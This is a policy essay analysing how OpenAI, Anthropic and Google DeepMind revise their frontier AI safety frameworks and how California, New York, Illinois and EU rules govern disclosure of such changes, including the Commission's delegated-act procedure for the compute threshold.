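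| Who decides | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not specified; the legal department runs the process, and two boards see material changes "for oversight" |
| What the company must publish | New text and a record of differences | Nothing specified | Material changes and the justification for them |
| Deadline for publishing | The day the change takes effect | None | 30 days after the change |

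Anthropic has to publish sooner than OpenAI, but only OpenAI has to give reasons, and only for changes to its second document that it considers material. OpenAI has 30 days to publish, so it could relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later.

OpenAI's strictest promise is in the older document, which has no disclosure rule. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, such as being able to devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets by itself, OpenAI promises to stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The newer document's top tier for cyberattacks covers nearly the same capability but does not automatically require a halt.

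This gap became important in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after determining that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the 2025 edition, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. It did pause one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that training on hold, and suspend many Astra projects until they could meet a tougher security standard.

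OpenAI presented the new measures as a tightening, and the pauses support that description. But the company was rewriting a limit just as that limit began to constrain it, and if the new edition weakens the promise to halt, the Preparedness Framework does not require the company to say so.

Google DeepMind's framework no longer names the councils that oversee decisions, which makes its procedure harder to compare.

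### The test missing from OpenAI's changelog

The changelog for OpenAI's April 2025 revision failed to list a change concerning fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples to improve it at one task. A tester who fine-tunes a model on virology problems, for example, may find abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Someone who stole the model could do the same.

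In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test base models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". In the 2025 framework, it asks testers to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, given the access OpenAI expects to allow. Fine-tuning appears here only as an example, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) OpenAI no longer explicitly requires the fine-tuned test for models whose weights stay on its servers.

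OpenAI's changelog lists twelve "key changes". In the sixth, the company says it gives more detail on how it draws out a model's abilities and "will consider a range of techniques". A reader can tell from this that something about testing has changed, but not that a promised test has become optional. Zhu found the same pattern across the industry.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said that he was happy overall to see the framework updated (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The closest OpenAI seems to have come to a public reply was when CyberScoop asked about its policies for a story on another model, GPT-4.1, and a spokesperson pointed to passages in the new framework.

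Those passages contain a reasonable defence, which is that testing a fine-tuned version of a model measures a danger that doesn't exist if nobody outside OpenAI can fine-tune it. OpenAI still tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a dangerous request, using the best available supporting software. If it lets customers fine-tune a model or releases the weights, it treats this as a significant change that can call for a new assessment.

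The argument works only as long as nobody steals the weights. Another problem comes from a footnote in the framework, where OpenAI says that a fine-tuned version of a model that fell below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. Such a reason would most obviously come from the test that OpenAI no longer promises to run on the original model.

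Setting the two editions side by side turns up other changes that the list omits:

- In 2023 OpenAI said that qualified independent third parties would audit its test results. In 2025 it said it would work with outside evaluators if it judged that a model warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".
- In 2023 it promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The later edition has no such trigger, and leaves testing during development to OpenAI's own forecasts of severe risk.

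*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long commentary on the revision, warns readers not to rely on OpenAI's list as a changelog because it is incomplete. The commentary also praises the new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which the list doesn't spell out either. Some of the omissions may therefore be careless, since a company trying to hide weakened commitments would have good reason to publicize its improvements.

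OpenAI was open about other retreats. It stated in the list that it would no longer treat persuasion as a risk under the framework and that it was giving safety drills lower priority. It was less direct about competitors. In the list, it mentions "maintaining responsible safeguards" if a rival releases a dangerous system, but it says only in the main text that it could adjust those safeguards. Within a day, Goldman and Kahn had gathered opinions from experts on both sides of the persuasion question. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought downgrading it was a mistake. A researcher who asked not to be named thought the company's terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with it, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

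Readers could debate the removal of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI had disclosed it. For the fine-tuning change, the public relied on a former employee who knew the old text well enough to notice that a sentence was gone. The debate did not bring persuasion back into the framework. OpenAI does address a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote to satisfy regulators, but it describes its approach there as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

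### Redlines for small edits only

Anthropic is more candid in its changelogs than OpenAI, but its updates page has left out some changes that the changelogs disclose. Version 2.1 of its policy ended the promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance. Anthropic discloses this and gives its reason in the changelog at the back of the policy, but its updates page describes the revision as "minor updates" and lists only the three additions. In April 2026, the changelog mentioned a change to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, but the updates page described only the other two changes.

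A redline exposes omissions like these. By late May 2026, Anthropic's updates page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Readers can therefore see every change in four of the smaller updates, but have to compare version 2.1 and the two largest rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0, with their predecessors themselves. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is also among the shortest. In it, Anthropic describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, which, as Zhu found, did not identify some of the smaller removals.

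The choice makes some sense, because a redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost every line and help nobody. The same is true of OpenAI's revision, which replaced a set of slides with a conventional report. After a rewrite, readers need a list of the old commitments, each marked as kept, changed or dropped. Such a list would take a few days to compile and would have exposed every omission described above. Neither company has included one in its policy.

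### Twelve entries in the Roadmap log

Anthropic keeps its best record of changes for its least binding promises, the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company describes these goals as public but not "hard commitments", and it logs changes to them on the same page as the roadmap. The log had twelve entries by 19 October 2026. In the table, the "moonshot" projects are ambitious security research, and the constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how its Claude models should behave.

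| Date in 2026 | Goal | What Anthropic recorded | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Moonshot projects | Launched two projects | Completed |
| 2 April | Data retention | Finished an internal report | Completed |
| 5 May | Data retention | Decided against a new goal and deleted the text | Removed without replacement |
| 5 May | Moonshot projects | Moved first phase from 15 May to 30 September | Delayed by 138 days |
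| 8 July | Roadmap for policymakers | Counted a published framework as meeting the goal | Completed |
| 10 July | Constitution | Changed when the 90-day deadline for publishing updates starts | Called a clarification; in effect a possible delay |
| 29 July | Moonshot projects | Corrected a date from 15 to 30 September | Clerical |
| 19 October | Moonshot projects | "Broadly achieved" the first phase | Completed, with a gap |
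| 19 October | General security | Added two areas | Added |
| 19 October | Finding ways round safeguards | Met the target early | Completed |
| 19 October | Constitution | Withdrew the goal while rethinking it | Retired |
| 19 October | Policy | Set two new goals | Added |

The log shows that Anthropic dropped the data retention goal because it thought other internal processes would keep the work moving, and that it announced the moonshot delay ten days before the original deadline. Someone who saw only the five current goals, which don't include data retention and all have target dates still ahead, could conclude that everything was on schedule.

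The log also lets readers check some of Anthropic's explanations. For example, Anthropic said it changed a deadline from 15 to 30 September to correct a typing error. The entry from May gives 30 September, which supports that explanation rather than a quiet two-week extension.

In the entry of 10 July, Anthropic says it "clarified" its deadline for updating the public constitution. It had planned to update it within 90 days of a relevant internal change, but now counts the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the changed text. If the company revised the constitution internally on 1 January and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 July, the public would see the new text by 1 April under the old wording and by 29 September under the new wording. Anthropic can fairly argue that a constitution matters to outsiders only once a model in use has learned from it. But that is a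 reason for changing the deadline, and "clarified" is an odd word for a change that could add six months. Anthropic did set out the old rule beside the new one, so readers can see the change for themselves.

It is debatable whether the moonshot delay broke Anthropic's promise not to lower its ambitions merely because it couldn't deliver. The company said it had moved people to more urgent security work, which is a choice of priorities and not quite an inability to deliver. In its October report on the first phase, it acknowledged that it had concentrated on testing how much extreme security would slow its work and had not focused on the matching physical protections.

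The retired goal is more troubling. It covered alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic reported that parts of the goal had become routine, that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than planned, and that it had stopped regularly running a check on training data that found nothing its other reviews had missed. These changes may be sensible, but they left alignment as the only one of the Roadmap's four original areas without a dated goal, although the Responsible Scaling Policy describes the Roadmap as containing concrete plans for all four. Twenty-two days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It had expected to complete most of its Roadmap goals by that point, including consistent alignment audits.

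Outsiders still can't verify much of the log, because they can't read the report on data retention or inspect the prototypes. The most precise claim concerns the automated system for finding ways round safeguards. Anthropic compared it with human participants in its reward programme on eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched the best human entry in the other. It took one or two days, while the reward programme took weeks or months. These figures are specific enough to dispute, but only Anthropic has the entries, and the comparison covered only biological weapons.

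### Reviewers who arrive after the decision

External review could replace some of this trust with evidence. Anthropic's policy automatically requires it only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the AI research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Anthropic itself determines whether a model has crossed the threshold.

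Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. This made reviews more independent, since management can no longer choose the reviewers alone. However, a review that the Trust requests may be private, so the public might never learn of it.

The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict about financial interests and personal relationships. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The rules are looser about dependence on the industry. Anthropic's example of reviewers to avoid is teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies, so an organisation that earned 90% of its income from AI developers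 could arguably still be allowed to review.

Timing limits what a reviewer can achieve. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, decide what to do about the model, and then send the report to the board and the Trust. Anthropic then has a week to send it to the reviewer, whom it asks to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer sees everything that Anthropic can lawfully share, and can criticise both the reasoning and the redactions. But the criticism may come 37 days after the board received the report, by which time the company may already have acted. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

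METR's three published assessments suggest that outside review has so far affected Anthropic's writing more than its actions. After the first, METR expected Anthropic to amend its public report. None of the three is known to have delayed a model or reversed a decision to release one.

The next Risk Report will test the rule that makes outside review compulsory. Anthropic's policy calls for a report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027. If that report is heavily redacted, the November declaration probably makes outside review compulsory. This is open to argument because Anthropic based the declaration on the overall pace of progress and on models it expected to build, while the rule refers to a particular model that crosses the threshold.

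Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that the board consulted the Trust before changing the policy and that someone updated the changelog. The reviewer isn't asked to assess whether the change made anyone less safe, and the policy doesn't say that Anthropic will publish the findings. According to the Roadmap, Anthropic recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside reviewers normally get.

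### What employees can report

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or by name, to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must receive it. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

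The policy also forbids retaliation and rules out contracts that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 Anthropic widened the reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. OpenAI's staff can also report violations, and may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. However, the Preparedness Framework includes no commitment to update the board regularly on these reports.

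These channels work only if employees know enough to notice a problem, and since July 2026 Anthropic has promised only that at least 200 of them will receive unredacted Risk Reports. Others with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Two hundred people is still a large group to share a corporate secret with, and the same revision requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version. But the policy does not specify who chooses the 200 or whether they must include people outside the teams that wrote the report.

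A wider readership would help employees catch breaches, but it would not give them a formal way to contest a revision. Anthropic's reporting process covers failures to follow the policy, and the company is still following its policy when it applies a weaker rule that the board has properly approved. An employee who thinks the old rule was better has no breach to report, but can argue against the change internally or in public.

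## Does holding a company to its published framework by law prevent weakening?

A company that weakens its framework and then follows the new version has not violated it, so a regulator enforcing the framework faces the same difficulty as an employee who objects to the revision. Several governments have nevertheless built their first laws on advanced AI around these frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, and the law requires the company to publish it or submit it to a regulator, and then to follow it. A company that breaks its commitments can then face a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

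The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has legally bound developers to their published frameworks since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds, safeguards and procedure for updating the framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the final form set by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires frameworks from 2028.

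In the EU, companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also show this in other ways and that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

### What a company owes when it changes the text

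| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | "Material" ones | "Material" ones | "Material" ones | Every update |
| Explanation owed | A justification | A justification | A justification | A changelog of how and why the text changed |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
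| Who must receive it | The public | The public; a state office may also demand frameworks | The public | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act, because the Code sets none. In each of the three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the fines shown.

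The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". The New York and Illinois laws don't either, so the company first decides whether it must explain a change. If OpenAI dropped a promised test from a legally required framework, as it did with one for fine-tuning in 2025, it could say the change was not material. The Attorney General could disagree, but would first have to notice that the test was gone. The EU Code avoids this problem by requiring a changelog for every update.

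Even for a material change, the US laws don't require the company to disclose that the new text is weaker. A statement like "We have updated our testing to reflect current practice" could serve as its justification, and no official has to accept that justification before the change takes effect. The company can publish it up to 30 days later.

One of the ten topics that these laws require a framework to cover is how the company updates it. Because the company must comply with its framework, the revision procedure becomes enforceable too. If a company promised 60 days' public notice before weakening any safeguard, California could fine it for giving none. The company would also have to give 60 days' notice before removing that promise. But no law requires such a promise, and a company that leaves it out can revise its framework faster and faces less legal risk.

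### Why the law can reward writing less

If the law holds companies to their published frameworks, a company that commits to running twelve named tests before each release breaks the law if it misses one. A company that commits only to "conduct appropriate testing" can run three tests, call them appropriate and probably comply. The first company's lawyers will notice that the easiest way to reduce its legal risk is to delete the list of tests.

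New York offers some protection against this. California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one, so a company would find it harder to defend a sentence promising appropriate testing in New York. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, so the state could ask for more detail without passing another law. It is unclear whether the state could use this power to require stronger safeguards, because the provision concerns reporting and publication.

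The fines are also small compared with company revenue. Gallagher put Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine on that revenue would be about $600 million. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the American fines do, but it could already do that before these laws existed.

An earlier, tougher draft of California's law required annual outside audits from 2030, which would have given the new auditing trade time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law has no audit requirement, and late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found the same pattern across the states, where the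 strictest bills failed and those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

Anthropic argued in December 2025 that a law that copies existing practice can still prevent companies from quietly abandoning it, writing that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". The company's own documents provided a test of that claim within weeks.

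### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Readers of its earlier endorsement of SB 53 could easily have expected the policy itself to become enforceable, because Anthropic said the bill formalised what it and many rivals already did, and gave the policy as its own example.

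The company's reason was that its voluntary policy should describe the company's view of what best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". The table compares the compliance framework with the voluntary policy as it stood when SB 53 took effect and after the February 2026 rewrite.

| | Voluntary policy, January 2026 | Compliance framework | Voluntary policy since February 2026 |
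|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated AI research |
| What happens at a threshold | Anthropic must have specified safeguards before it trains or deploys further | Anthropic explains its "approach to mitigations"; Gallagher finds none that bind it | Anthropic keeps its current protections against chemical and biological misuse; several stronger safeguards are recommendations to the industry |

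Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, and argues that Anthropic put its detailed commitments where the law did not cover them. On 24 February 2026, 54 days after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back dangerous models. SB 53 did not prevent this because the promise was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic still announced and explained the change, so its December prediction held in this case, though for reasons that had little to do with the law. A legal duty to justify changes might have been more useful for the smaller removals that Zhu found missing from the announcement, if someone considered them material.

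But the compliance framework covers more risks than the voluntary policy now does. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy in February, but its *Voluntary commitments* page, written after that change, still lists them as risks the compliance framework covers. SB 53 probably explains the difference, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with either kind of weapon, and a framework that ignored them would be open to challenge. The legal definition therefore seems to have kept both risks in the compliance framework after Anthropic dropped them from the voluntary policy, although listing a risk does not guarantee any particular level of protection.

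The Attorney General might also argue that the voluntary policy is legally a framework, regardless of what Anthropic calls it. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the policy rather well. Anthropic could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has published one. If a court sided with the state, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing ambitious policies. That risk is probably the best defence of keeping two documents, though Anthropic did not mention it in its announcement.

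SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. This applies regardless of which document is the official one, so Anthropic could be breaking the law if it falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, even though that policy was not binding. The prohibition exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it doesn't stop a company from withdrawing a promise and truthfully saying so.

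OpenAI splits its promises similarly, and its automatic halt at the "Critical" level also appears only in the voluntary document. In both cases, the most burdensome promise is in the document that the company can more safely break. But this is a pattern across only two companies, and each may have wanted one short text that would satisfy regulators in several places.

### Two arguments over wording

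In February 2026, within two months of SB 53 taking effect, disputes arose over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think. Both concerned a few words in a framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its model without safeguards that a "High" rating for cybersecurity required, and OpenAI said the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would have thought that OpenAI had followed its framework as written.

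The dispute with Google was about when an updated model counts as a new one. Google argued that its earlier tests covered the Deep Think update because that mode still ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro for the seven days before its release. The timing makes this plausible, but a company can also improve a reasoning mode without replacing the underlying model.

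In principle, SB 53 covers this situation. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Google's document was a week late if Gallagher is right, but if Google is right, the case depends on whether the update was a substantial modification. The law leaves each company to describe in its framework how it decides that.

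Gallagher reports no action by any regulator in either case. An investigation could have been under way in private, so the lack of reported action does not mean that the Attorney General found both companies innocent. A prosecutor would also have had to show that the disputed promise was part of the document the law covers, which is harder when a company has more than one document.

Ambiguous wording would not automatically excuse OpenAI in court, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers what a company states about its risks, not whether it followed its framework. A judge would have to decide what the wording meant, but the company chose it and can make the next version vaguer. The EU Code requires signatories to interpret its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk. If lawmakers applied the same rule to companies' own frameworks, unclear sentences would be read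 in favour of more safety, and companies would have less reason to write vaguely.

### What an auditor can check

Illinois has gone further than the other states on verification by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and must report any material departure from the law's requirements and the company's reasons for it.

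One of those requirements is to publish and justify material changes. An auditor will therefore have to consider whether the company explained every material change, which gives someone outside the company a say in what "material" means. An auditor would also have had to decide whether OpenAI interpreted its cybersecurity rule correctly. But the audit is annual, so that decision could have come many months after the model's release.

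The company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient. The state is guaranteed only a redacted report, whereas the EU's AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework.

A more basic limit is that the auditor checks compliance and isn't asked whether the framework is any good. Gallagher expects Anthropic to pass an audit of its compliance framework because she thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She can't know the company's motive, but whatever it was, an honest audit of a company that promises little will find that it kept its promises. In the invented example above, the auditor would report the company that ran eleven tests and pass the one that ran three.

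### Minimum content in the EU Code

The European Commission's Code deals with this more directly, because it sets a minimum for what a company's framework must contain. For each risk that the Code lists as serious enough to require it, a company must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must describe the safeguards that each level would require, and estimate when its models will pass the highest level any of them has reached so far. It must also keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art".

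Several of the changes described earlier would be hard to reconcile with these rules if a company made them in the framework it uses to comply with the Code. Google DeepMind replaced a doubling in the pace of AI research with a reference to "historical rates", which is hard to describe as measurable. In 2025 Anthropic stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance, but the Code requires that there always be a next level. xAI removed its cyberattack thresholds, which it would have had to replace under the Code.

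The Code contains a requirement similar to the promise Anthropic withdrew. A signatory may "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. A company that follows the Code can therefore drop its voluntary promise to pause and still have a duty not to proceed when the risks are unacceptable.

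However, the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable, so it could loosen them while its duty stays the same. It would have to justify the new criteria, include a safety margin and show the AI Office the new text within five business days. Those steps make a quiet change difficult, but preventing an open one depends on the AI Office being willing to tell a large company that its framework is no longer state of the art. The AI Office will find this easier if one company abandons a practice that its rivals keep than if they all abandon it together.

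The Code's annual assessment also goes further than the Illinois audit in one respect, because it must cover whether the framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it. But the company carries out the assessment itself. Requiring an outside auditor to examine both adequacy and compliance would be stronger than either approach.

### Should someone else write the standards?

Gallagher would stop companies from writing their own frameworks at all, and points to accounting as a model. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit with technical expertise, writes the rules that auditors apply to companies listed on the American stock market, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. If each company could define profit for itself, investors would learn very little from its accounts, even if auditors had verified every figure.

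She also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets". A government would set outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that compete to develop ways to achieve them. This could produce new methods faster than a single public agency would. But if companies choose their own regulator, the regulators may compete by being lenient, so the arrangement depends on the government checking their results and withdrawing licences from those that fall short.

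The comparison with accounting is persuasive about who should write the rules, but less persuasive about whether anyone can write them yet. Accountants disagree about how to value many things, but they can measure them in money, and nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. An independent standard-setter would also have to revise its standards, possibly under pressure from the same companies, so it would need its own rules for disclosing and justifying weaker standards.

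Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as the main opponent of this approach, considers it a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe what a framework must contain. He argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Anthropic's first threshold for self-copying, which the company relaxed after about a year, supports his argument. If a legislature had copied that threshold into law in 2023, companies might have spent years guarding against the wrong thing while the more serious risks had no threshold.

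California's legislators apparently had similar doubts about the one technical number they did set. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, which currently uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because much of a framework isn't technical. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best existing provisions on each criterion, the result scored 75% for risk governance (such as who decides and who checks), compared with 20% for the median company. For analysing and evaluating risks, it scored only 39%, compared with 17%. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that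 methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be invented.

Immature science is therefore a good reason not to fix capability thresholds in a statute, but a poor reason to let the company decide how it revises its framework. A legislature doesn't need to know how dangerous a model is to require a full redline, a label on every change that lowers protection, and publication before the change takes effect. A company could still weaken its framework under these requirements, but it would be much harder to do so without readers noticing, even through changes the company considers immaterial.

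Some of the companies now say they want more than this. In December 2025 Anthropic was still asking Congress for "flexible, lightweight requirements". In 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with mandatory testing and published summaries of the results. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risks, define thresholds or set up the bodies that assess models.

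The order in which Congress acts matters because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Anthropic argues that Congress should override them only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in the company's own proposal. If Congress followed the White House's recommendation, American companies could no longer have even a duty to explain a material change within 30 days.

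## How can the European Commission change a technical limit, and who can stop it?

The EU's lawmakers let the European Commission, the EU's executive body, change the AI Act's training threshold, whereas California's legislature kept the power to change its own threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Only new legislation can change most of the AI Act, but the Commission can revise certain parts itself, including the list of high-risk uses of AI and the number of training operations above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" (European Commission, 2025).

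*Article 51*, the part of the European Union's AI Act that classifies models, sets that number at 10²⁵. A company whose model exceeds it must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack, according to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### From draft to delegated act

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the terms for delegated acts. A law that gives the Commission this power has to define its aims, content, scope and duration, and the essential choices have to stay in the law itself. Article 97 of the AI Act adds the practical conditions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, restated most of them with few changes. To move the compute threshold, the Commission would take these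 steps:

1. It drafts the act and consults experts chosen by the member states, who advise but have no vote.
2. It normally publishes the draft and takes public comments for four weeks. It can leave this step out, and did so in 2022 for gas and nuclear power.
3. It adopts the act, states its reasons and notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect.
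5. After publication, those entitled to sue have about two months to ask the EU courts to annul it.

The act therefore takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, and objecting is hard. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against the objection. The Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither can amend the act, so they must accept or reject it as a whole.

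The population rule matters for the AI threshold because France and Germany, which want it raised, together have about 34% of the EU's people. The other 25 countries have about 66%. If the Commission raised the threshold and France, Germany and one other country the size of Austria did not object, the Council could not block the change.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, by the same majorities. This prevents further changes, but acts already in force stay valid. The power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either institution opposes this.

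Member states, Parliament and the Council can challenge an act in court without showing that it affects them. Companies, cities and campaign groups generally have to show at least that it concerns them directly. The judges check whether the Commission stayed within its powers, followed the procedure and avoided obvious errors, but not whether they would have chosen a different limit themselves.

The Commission has adopted well over a thousand delegated acts since the procedure began in December 2009, and Parliament and the Council have blocked a few dozen at most. The veto may still influence other acts, because the Commission may drop or soften a draft when it expects to lose. Vetoes can block stricter rules as well as weaker ones. In 2016 Parliament voted 393 to 305 to block rules on baby food because it thought they allowed too much sugar. In 2019 the Council unanimously blocked a longer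 list of countries with a high risk of money laundering, which would have meant stricter checks on transactions involving them.

In a later dispute over the same list, Parliament's veto delayed a relaxation by a little over a year. In April 2024 Parliament blocked an act that would have taken the United Arab Emirates, Gibraltar and Panama off the list. The Commission removed all three in a new act in June 2025, which Parliament did not block.

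### Who wants a higher AI threshold?

France was the first to ask for an update to the threshold, in a government paper of 20 January 2025 described in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). It wanted the update before the duties for model developers began on 2 August that year. The request was part of France's contribution to a package for simplifying EU rules, and in the same paper France asked for measures to help European AI start-ups. Germany joined the request, and *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms.

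*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for a threshold of 10²⁶ "in the near term", on the grounds that 10²⁵ catches models less capable than those lawmakers had intended to cover. Some experts worried about AI risk also want a revision. Yoshua Bengio, a well-known AI researcher, supported updating the threshold and adding a way for companies to rebut the presumption.

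In 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models probably exceeded the threshold, which favours raising it. He also said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach leading capabilities with less computing power, which favours lowering it. Pinsent Masons thought a rise would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, made after criticism from the American government and from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

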